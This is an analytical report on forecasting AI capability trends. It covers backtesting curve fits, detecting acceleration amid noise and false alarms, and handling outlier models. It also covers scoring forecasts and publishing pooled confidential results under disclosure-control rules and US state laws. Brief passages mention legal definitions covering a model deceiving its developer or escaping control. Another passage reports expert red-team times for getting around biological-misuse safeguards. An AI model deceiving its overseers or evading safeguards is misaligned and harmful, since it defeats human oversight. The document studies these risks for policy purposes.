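For everyone else, the publisher would interpret the file in a short quarterly issue. The publisher would announce the issue dates a year ahead and set the data cutoff one month before publication. The front page should show the cutoff as prominently as the publication date. On the last day before printing, the publisher could add a box naming any important models released since the cutoff, without scores. The box would take an hour to write, and readers would know from it that the frontier may have advanced.

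An annual volume can cover work that needs more time, such as re-estimating the whole series, reviewing the methods and examining effects outside the tests. It can take four months to produce, provided its capability figures aren't presented as current. It could print the latest quarterly figures with their dates and refer readers to the data file for newer ones.

Between quarterly issues, the publisher would release a one-page bulletin when the frontier crosses a threshold. The publisher would set this threshold in advance, because a developer may want attention for a record, while officials may prefer silence about a dangerous capability. The bulletin would describe a single result, with its error range and test setup, and the next quarterly issue would confirm or correct it. If bulletins start to come out more often than quarterly issues, the regular schedule has become too slow.

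## Fitting the trend and testing for acceleration

Each capability report adds a few points to a series, and a forecaster has to choose a curve to fit to them. A straight line and a curve that bends upward can fit the same points equally well, yet give very different dates for reaching a distant threshold. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for a curve. A backtest is more informative because it scores the curve on data later than the points used to fit it.

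### Eight curves and four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI ran backtests on four measures of capability, fitting eight curves to each. Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study, one from question-level results on several mathematics benchmarks and one from results on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

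| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for all others | A jump and a new pace when reasoning models appeared |
| A line with at most one bend | One change, on a date estimated from the data |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
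| Power law | Rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a finite date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added those models to the fitting data one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting the remaining scores each time. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period it had chosen in advance. It also removed a few observations at a time to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

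Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on at least one measure, so the long-range forecast remains uncertain. A fit with two straight lines implies that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since, while an exponential fit implies that it is still speeding up. Their forecasts can agree closely six months ahead but differ by years on when a distant threshold will be reached.

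The backtest also somewhat favours the winner. Epoch AI estimated each line from earlier data only, but it decided in 2026 to give reasoning models their own line. Nobody could have drawn that line in June 2024, because the first reasoning models came out that September. The study also did not use vintages, since it relied on a 2026 version of METR's suite. The three measures that agree are not fully independent, because the mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath.

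Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. If this explains the difference, the acceleration is real but narrower than the index suggests. A forecaster interested in automated programming should then use the steeper line, while someone forecasting work that is harder to check has little reason to.

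The exception could also be due to too little data, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A report could settle this by keeping one or two series on tasks that developers don't train for. If those series stay linear while the index accelerates, readers will know the acceleration isn't general.

### How more releases can look like faster progress

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways, because the choice of data points can by itself make a trend appear to accelerate. The four versions used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases of three developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next. Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four.

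If each release counts as one data point, a year with ten releases has five times the weight of a year with two, both when fitting a line and when scoring a backtest. If progress was also faster in the year with more releases, a single line fitted to all the points will be too steep for the period as a whole.

Using the best score on each day removes this problem but introduces another. Suppose ability inside the companies rises steadily by 14 points a year, and they release a new model every six months. The best public score matches internal ability at each release, then falls 7 points behind before the next, so it trails by 3.5 points on average. With monthly releases, it trails by only 0.6. If companies moved from six-monthly to monthly releases over a year, the average public score would rise by about 17 points instead of 14, and progress would look 21% faster with no change in the research.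 Drawing a sloping line between records avoids this effect.

Noise adds to the problem, because each release is another chance for a lucky score. If four equally capable models are each measured with noise of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.1 points too high on average, whereas a single model's score would have no such bias. A publisher can check for this by retesting a new record holder on tasks that weren't used to set the record.

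Combining data from several developers can also show an acceleration when no single developer has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. The same can happen at the capability frontier. If one developer gains 10 points a year and another starts further behind but gains 20, the frontier's slope doubles when the second overtakes the first, although neither has changed pace.

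### How long an acceleration takes to show

Suppose the ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and its pace then doubles to 28. How soon a report could detect the change depends on the noise in each reading, which is about 2 points on this index. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A 90% interval of that width corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.1.

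The publisher fits a new line to the readings taken since the change. The standard error of its slope is

SE = *σ* / √Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *σ* is the noise in one reading, *tᵢ* is the time of each reading in years and *t̄* is the average of those times. With two readings a quarter apart, each is 0.125 years from the average. The squares add up to 0.03125, whose square root is 0.177, so the standard error is 2 / 0.177, or 11.3 points a year. The doubled slope is 14 points a year above the old one, which is only 1.2 standard errors.

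A third reading, another quarter later, lowers the standard error to 5.7. The readings are now 0.25, 0 and 0.25 years from their average date, and the squares of these distances add up to 0.125. The same doubling now equals 2.5 standard errors. The last column of the table gives the chance that the estimated slope will be at least two standard errors above the old one.

| Readings | Time covered | Number of readings | Standard error of the slope | Size of the doubling in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
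|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 3 months | 2 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 22% |
| Monthly | 3 months | 4 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Quarterly | 6 months | 3 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 68% |
| Monthly | 6 months | 7 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Quarterly | 12 months | 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | over 99% |

The length of time the readings cover matters more than how often they are taken. Three quarterly readings over six months give nearly twice as clear a signal as four monthly readings over three months. If the interval between readings stays the same, the signal grows roughly with the time covered to the power 1.5, so doubling that time makes the signal nearly three times as strong. Within a fixed period, the signal grows at best with about the square root of the number of readings.

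Monthly reporting probably helps even less than the table shows. The table is calculated as if each reading had its own error, but if the same model holds the record for three months, its three readings share one error. A publisher can reduce the noise more effectively by adding benchmarks at the right difficulty than by reporting monthly. Halving the noise doubles every figure in the fifth column.

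Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the pace rises by half, from 14 to 21, every figure in that column halves, and quarterly readings take a year to reach 2.8 standard errors. The same arithmetic applies to a slowdown, so a complete halt would take as long to confirm as a doubling.

The example also assumes that the publisher knows the old slope and the date of the change. The old slope is usually well measured, but the date is a serious problem, because someone who searches a noisy series for a bend will often find one even if the trend hasn't changed.

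### False alarms

Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They simulated histories in which the capability of new models suddenly began rising faster while benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from these histories, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

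With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if it affected every new model, and a fourfold one only slightly sooner. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when the acceleration affected all new models rather than only a quarter of them.

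The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of artificial histories with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is partly because the slope has a standard error of 11.3 after two quarterly readings (see the table above), so chance alone would push the estimate past 28 about one time in nine even if the true slope stayed at 14. The method also chooses the date of the bend, which creates many more opportunities for a false alarm.

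Suppose one period in ten contains a doubling and the method detects every one. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method, which they call ad hoc, to flag possible accelerations for further study.

On the real record, the method found that the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the test would have missed the best-supported acceleration in the record, even though it flagged more than a third of histories with no acceleration. A fixed threshold handles such cases badly, so a report should print the estimated ratio and its interval whether or not the ratio passes.

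The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% that October. Reasoning models appeared between those dates, so they are a better explanation for the October acceleration than for the April one.

A publisher can reduce false alarms by writing down the test before the data arrive. It would name the series, the old slope, the start date for the new line and the threshold, and run the test once per issue. Even so, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has roughly a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in four independent issues. Using a stricter threshold, or requiring the next issue to confirm the result, would lower that figure but delay the finding by a quarter.

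### The case for a plateau

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed one that does. In their view, each new technology improves quickly when it is young and then flattens, tracing an S-curve. They divide AI progress into base capability, which comes from data and model size, and reasoning, and they multiply the two:

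time horizon = *γ*₁ · base · (1 + *γ*₂ · reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. Because the model multiplies these S-curves, they can look like one continuous exponential when they start at different times. As one technology flattens, the next is still rising fast enough to keep the product growing. Ge and colleagues prove that such a product rises roughly exponentially at first, grows at a declining rate as each S-curve in turn passes its inflection point (where it starts to flatten), and levels off after the last one. Continued growth then depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

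They fitted this model to METR's results for 15 record-setting AI models, the newest from November 2025. Base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, with an inflection point in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, and they scored both curves on those errors. They acknowledge this, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. Their aim was to show that exponential forecasts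 are fragile, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

Results that the paper didn't include conflict with both versions. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's best horizons around June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the single curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling in December, two months before the paper. Eleven days after the paper's date, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about three times the upper end of that range.

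The two-part model stayed consistent with the data for longer because it predicted no plateau before July. But in November the frontier time horizon was about 40 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling from o3 gives only about 10 hours for that date. The exponential that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic was therefore too low by a factor of four, though METR's change of tasks makes the exact factor uncertain. The ECI shows no flattening either, and its November record is above the trend.

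This doesn't refute the broader idea that AI advances through a series of S-curves. Pretraining improved quickly again in 2026, and a supporter could count that as the next breakthrough in the series. But the theory isn't much use to forecasters if its supporters can add another S-curve after each surprise. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how high the current curve can go. Publishers should include at least one flattening curve in their backtests, because a real plateau would otherwise show up only as a growing error in every forecast.

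### One model far above the trend

Forecasters often have to react to a single surprising model before there is enough data for a formal test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a recent example. The scores of Anthropic's record-setting models on the AECI, the company's capability index, had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

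To measure the change, Anthropic fitted two lines to the series and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It placed the bend at each of the three preceding models in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, which gives the lowest ratio, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6, which gives the highest. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart. By the formula above, noise of 2 points would give it a standard error of 17 points a year. The real error was probably larger, since Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

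Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Any publisher that reports a break should run this check. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward but did not know whether later models would continue the faster pace.

The blog post calculated what the steepest slope would mean for METR's time horizon. The jump would be worth 2.86 doublings, which would put Mythos Preview at 87 hours. If the horizon then doubled every month, it would pass 11,000 hours by the end of the year. The upper end of METR's May interval for Mythos Preview was 55 hours, and even in November the frontier was only at about 40 hours. The post had called the monthly doubling unlikely and the jump probably an outlier, and it was right not to extrapolate from the jump.

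Claude Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as evidence that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size, and added that Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. If Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But nine days is far too short for Mythos Preview to have helped build its successors, so Opus 4.7's score is little evidence about the pace of progress afterwards.

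Outside tests gave mixed results. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the trend predicted on a different cybersecurity benchmark, from Microsoft. How far a model departs from the trend can therefore depend heavily on which tests are used, even within one field.

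The most useful thing a report can do is state what each explanation predicts for the next comparable model. The table does this for a model released about five months after Mythos Preview.

| Explanation | Expected distance above the old line |
|---|---|
| A fluke of measurement, or one unusual model | about 0 points |
| A one-off step, followed by the old pace | about 6 points |
| A doubling of the pace from April | about 11 points |

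Claude Mythos 5.1 provided the test on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives it an AECI of 162, which is above the old line by about the same margin as other recent models in its class. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole line upward once, without permanently speeding up progress. The evidence favours that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the 95% interval runs from 158 to 169, and the upper end, 7 points above the estimate, is consistent with a doubled pace.

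METR later estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A step of 5.8 points within a year would account for a rise only about 1.4 times as fast, so the two readings don't fully agree.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether an outlier is treated as a step or as the start of a steeper slope. Suppose a threshold is two years away on the old line. A step of 5.8 points brings it to about 19 months away, or about nine months if the pace has also doubled. Until a second comparable model arrives, a report should keep the old line, draw a parallel one through the outlier, and publish the date that each implies. Dropping the outlier would hide the step if it is real, but fitting the slope to it would make the forecast depend too much on a single reading.

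The same problem now arises with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. If the frontier had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have reached about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points higher. The difference could again be a one-time step, a faster pace or partly luck.

### Forecasts that the next issue can score

In April, Anthropic candidly wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue, but this gave readers no forecast to score. A capability report can also print a short list of forecasts with probabilities, then score them in the next issue. For Fable 5.2, it might give a 60% chance that the next record model will be between 3 and 9 points above the old trend line.

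The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a report's forecasts with a plain extrapolation of the trend.

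| Forecast for the next quarter | Report | Trend alone | Happened? | Report's score | Trend's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record of at least 177 | 70% | 55% | yes | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| ECI record of at least 181 | 25% | 10% | no | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50% time horizon of at least 80 hours | 60% | 45% | yes | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Open-weight gap under six months | 40% | 50% | no | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.12 | 0.19 |

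The comparison with the trend matters more than the score, because anyone can score well by predicting near-certainties. In this example, the publisher's judgement improved on the trend. If it didn't do so over several years, readers would do better to extend the trend line themselves, and the publisher would have good reason to print only the line.

Each forecast needs a specified figure to settle it and a rule for what happens if that figure never appears. For example, if METR doesn't test the strongest model in a given quarter, a forecast about that model's time horizon should be void rather than wrong. The publisher should avoid forecasting its own decisions, and someone outside the team should do the scoring.

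We can't learn much about a forecaster from a few forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives twenty events an 80% chance each, we would expect 16 to happen, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unsurprising. A quarterly report with four forecasts per issue needs more than a year to accumulate even twenty. Ten per issue would be better, and the publisher should include the full record in every issue so that bad quarters stay visible.

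Some forecasters already check their own forecasts in public, as Cotra did in March with a January forecast of time horizons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits that an earlier article by the same author "completely failed to anticipate" the jump, then gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research before 2028. Because that forecast has a date, readers can check it later. They can also check dated scenarios, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which judged that AI's effect on research was several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

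Ho and colleagues' forecast of 4.4 units by October 2028 can already be checked against interim results. Their trend line passes through about 3.35 in November 2026, which their formula converts to a time horizon of 40 hours. That is almost exactly METR's latest figure, so the forecast is on schedule by this measure. But the ECI record of 174 corresponds to about 3.66 on their scale, which puts the frontier nearly seven months ahead of the line and makes the forecast too cautious. The paper doesn't specify which measure should decide whether the forecast was right.

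## Pooling confidential results without hiding the leader

Suppose five AI developers each gain 14 points a year on a capability index, and then one doubles its pace to 28. A government that tests all five in confidence might pool their results, which means publishing combined or anonymised figures in place of each developer's own. If it publishes only the average, the reported gain rises from 14 points a year to (4 × 14 + 28) / 5, or 16.8. Readers would think progress had sped up by a fifth, but if the faster developer is also the leader, the frontier's pace has doubled.

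The table shows what other summary figures would have revealed. The five developers start at 160, 157, 154, 151 and 148 points, and the last three columns give the results a year later.

| | Start | Nobody speeds up | The leader doubles its pace | The last-placed developer doubles its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 154 | 168 | 170.8 | 170.8 |
| Median | 154 | 168 | 168 | 171 |
| Maximum (the frontier) | 160 | 174 | 188 | 176 |
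| Gap between first and second | 3 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| Spread from first to last | 12 | 12 | 26 | 11 |

The mean is the same whichever developer speeds up, and the leader's acceleration doesn't affect the median. The maximum reflects that acceleration, and the gap between first and second shows that one company has pulled ahead of the rest. A forecaster who had only the mean and added 16.8 points a year to the starting frontier of 160 would expect the frontier to reach 188 after 20 months, when it actually takes 12. If 5 points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, as on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leader's extra 14 points mean its AI can complete tasks about seven times as long.

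The maximum can also hide a coming speedup. In the last column, the fast developer starts 12 points behind and needs about ten months to overtake the leader. Until then, the frontier rises at its old pace, and a forecaster could foresee the speedup only from the developers' individual growth rates.

### How statistical agencies protect firms

Statistical agencies have a similar problem when an industry has only a few companies. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), sets out the usual rules for deciding whether a total is safe to publish. In the table, *X* is the total, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are its largest and second-largest contributions.

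| Rule | The total is unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | fewer than *n* firms contribute, where *n* is usually 3 |
| Dominance | the *n* largest firms together contribute more than *k*% of *X* |
| *p*% rule | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is less than *p*% of *x*₁ |

The minimum is three firms because, with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's. Even a large number of firms isn't always enough. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The region's total is very close to that company's figure, and its competitors will know which company it is.

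The *p*% rule is designed to guard against the best-informed rival, which is normally the second-largest firm. Suppose the total is 100,000 and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Neither firm contributes more than 90% of the total, so the total passes a dominance rule with *n* = 1 and *k* = 90. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest contributes at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure. The *p*% rule would block publication for any *p* above 2.

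An agency usually leaves an unsafe figure blank, which statisticians call suppressing the cell. Often it has to suppress a safe figure as well, because readers could otherwise work out the missing one by subtraction. If a sector's total is 56,600 and two of its three parts are 47,600 and 8,002, the third must be 998.

According to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), Britain's Statistics of Trade Act 1947 bars tables that would disclose information about an individual business, unless that business consents in writing. British law also limits counts, so official statisticians shouldn't reveal the exact number of businesses behind a figure if there are fewer than five.

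### Why the frontier fails these rules

The best score always describes one company, so it fails the minimum frequency rule however many developers a government tests. The gap between first and second place also fails, because it depends on only two companies. The runner-up could add the gap to its own score to get the leader's exact score. The frontier's growth rate also describes a single company while the same developer leads.

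Hiding the leader's figure is less of a problem in economic statistics, where most readers want totals for whole industries. Agencies therefore try to preserve the large totals and suppress small cells where they must. A forecaster of AI progress needs the leader's figure more than the group's.

An average of five developers passes the minimum frequency rule, but it may protect the leader less than it seems to. In the example, the five scores average 170.8, so they sum to 854. The second-placed developer knows its own score is 171. If it can also estimate the scores of the three developers below it to within about 2 points each, it can calculate the leader's score to within about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to reveal a 17-point lead. Pooling can therefore hide an acceleration from the public while still revealing it to the rivals the leader most wants to hide it from.

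Publishing two averages can reveal the leader's score exactly. If one table gives a mean of 170.8 for all five developers and another gives a mean of 166.5 for the four without the leader, the leader's score is 5 × 170.8 − 4 × 166.5 = 188. This could easily happen by accident when a developer takes part in one set of tests but not another, or joins the programme between two issues of the report.

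The *p*% rule works for quantities such as spending or compute, but not for index points. An index has an arbitrary zero, so adding 1,000 to every score would make the total look much safer to publish without protecting anyone. A publisher should instead work out how far off, in points, the best-informed rival's estimate of the leader's score would be, and decide whether that error is large enough to protect the leader.

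### The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

The main official example of anonymised results is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AISI published in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | under 5%, late 2023 | 42%, mid-2025 |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
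| Length of cyber task completed half the time | under 10 minutes, early 2023 | over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |

In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

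The report doesn't label models or companies, and AISI withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. But its charts include lines that track the best result so far rather than the average. If one developer had sharply raised the best result, the line would have shown it. AISI therefore publishes, without the developer's name, the kind of figure that a business survey would have to suppress.

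Removing the name gives limited protection. The charts plot results by model release date, and some mark which models are reasoning models, so a reader with a list of releases could often guess which company set a record. Guessing is harder when several companies release models close together, as four did in late 2025.

A forecaster can work out a lot from the published figures. The length of cyber tasks rose at least sixfold in about 29 months, so it doubled at least once every 11 months or so. AISI fitted all the points and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, which it describes as an upper bound. The expert baselines also show how much room each test has left. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61%. On biology troubleshooting, experts scored 44% and the best systems did almost 90% better, which is about 83%, so that series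 can't rise much further however fast AI improves.

Without names, a forecaster can't tell whether one company set all the records or several took turns, so an apparent acceleration may only reflect a change of leader. The forecaster also can't look up the same model's time horizon, training compute or index score, and so can't use these results to link AISI's tests to anyone else's.

Anonymity also prevents readers from correcting known errors. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. Those early scores may be too high for their dates, which would make progress look slower than it was. AISI acknowledges this, but readers can't tell which points are affected. AISI also sometimes improves the tools and instructions around a model before recording its score, and readers can't tell which models received this help.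 For one leading model, it raised success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

In a few places, the report shows the spread of results without naming anyone. It states that two frontier models passed 60% on the self-replication tasks, so readers know the top result wasn't an outlier. It also compares the safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get around the other's. Reporting only the average, about three and a half hours, would have hidden this difference. Similar details for every capability trend would have helped forecasters with little loss of confidentiality.

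The report does measure one lead directly, that of closed models over open ones, but AISI used public data for this. The lead was four months on Artificial Analysis' index and up to eight months on METR's time horizons.

### What three US states will collect

Three American states have passed laws that will give their officials confidential evidence from several developers. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

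All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These summaries could give officials regular information about models that nobody outside the company can test.

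| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| First annual state report | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 | by 1 January 2029 |
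| What that report must include | Anonymised, combined information on safety incidents | The same, plus anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models | The same as in New York |

The public will learn much less than the states do. All three laws exempt the internal-use summaries from public records requests, and California's annual report has to cover only critical safety incidents. These are incidents that involve death or injury, other harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. If a company's unreleased model doubled the pace of frontier progress without any such incident, the report would not have to mention it, so readers could not tell from a year without incidents whether AI was progressing quickly or slowly.

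Companies will have little anonymity if there are only one or two incidents. New York's office must also publish a list of registered large developers, so readers will know which companies an unnamed incident could have come from. The Government Analysis Function calls this "response knowledge" and warns that someone who knows a business is in the data has a much better chance of identifying it.

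New York and Illinois have more freedom to publish something useful to forecasters, because their reports can include any information the responsible office considers relevant to safety. New York's office can also consider new rules that require developers to report or publish more. Its annual report could, for example, state how many developers had found faster progress in their internal models than in the previous year. But all three laws forbid the annual reports from compromising trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a company might well argue that its rate of progress is a trade secret.

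Some information will be published under the companies' own names. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, each law requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. In Illinois, these summaries must be machine-readable, so forecasters could collect them automatically. Companies may redact sensitive parts but must, where possible, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which the other two laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must publish the audit report with redactions, but the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, not how capable its models are.

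The compute threshold may leave a larger gap than the redactions. It counts later training as well as the original run, but according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. So a state could receive every summary the law requires and still have no information about some of the strongest models. California can correct this, because its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

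### The federal testing framework

The US government may have better evidence than any state. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By October, an analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

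Thirty days is a fairly short head start, since the frontier time horizon grows by about a fifth in that period at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The comparison is more valuable, because officials could run the same tests on several companies' newest models before any of them came out, giving them a series of results that forecasters outside government don't have.

The government could publish how many models it received each quarter, how many developers submitted them, and how long each model waited between submission and release. Even these administrative figures, which don't describe what a model can do, would help forecasters distinguish a slowdown in research from a delay in government review.

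### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of a model's abilities could help an attacker decide which model to misuse or steal. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records law. It reasoned that publishing them could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with.

Trade secrets are a more ordinary concern. If a government reveals that one company has suddenly doubled its pace, rivals learn that some new method works and may redirect their research to find it. The Government Analysis Function notes that recent business data can be especially valuable to competitors.

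The most persuasive argument to forecasters for confidentiality is that exposure can reduce the supply of data. A company that realises its rivals can work out its figures may refuse to answer the next survey, as *Magnitude tabular data* warns, or may give inaccurate answers if the survey is compulsory. AISI relies on developers for access to their models, sometimes before release. If the leader in the example withdrew after a report exposed it, the measured frontier would fall from 188 to 171. That 17-point error is more than a year's progress at the old pace, and a far greater loss to readers than the omission of the leader's name.

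A legal duty to report makes companies less likely to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The state laws penalise materially false statements, with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. But a company can comply with a summary that is true and too vague to be useful.

These arguments are strong for test details and for recent results published under a company's name. They are much weaker for a rounded growth rate, which doesn't reveal how the company achieved it, and weaker still for a model that anyone can already test. Companies also don't always insist on secrecy. Anthropic, for example, chose to publish the pretraining loss of three models it hadn't released.

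### Growth rates and ranges

A publisher that can't print the leader's score could print the frontier's growth instead. In the example, readers would learn that the frontier had gained 28 points in a year, up from 14, but not that it stood at 188. This works only if the starting level is secret, because readers who know that the frontier was at 160 a year earlier can add 28 to get the current score.

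Publishing every developer's growth rate without names would reveal more. A list of 28, 14, 14, 14 and 14 shows that one developer has doubled its pace, even if it is in last place. The report would also need to state whether that developer is near the frontier, since this determines whether the frontier is already moving faster or might later.

Ranges hide the level more reliably. Suppose the report gives the frontier only in bands of 10 points. Starting from 160, the frontier reaches the next band after 8.6 months at the old pace and after 4.3 months at the doubled one. Readers could therefore detect the change of pace quite well without knowing the leader's exact score. A single crossing is unreliable evidence, though, because a 2-point error in the score would shift its date by nearly two months at the old pace. Wider bands hide the leader's score better, but readers have to wait longer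 for each crossing.

The report could describe the spread in the same way, by giving the number of developers within 10 points of the frontier. At the start of the example there are four, including the leader. If the leader doubles its pace, it is the only one in that range after about six months. British rules for business surveys would forbid publishing a count that small, so a government whose testing is voluntary should get the developers' agreement to publish it in advance.

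### Delayed results and alerts

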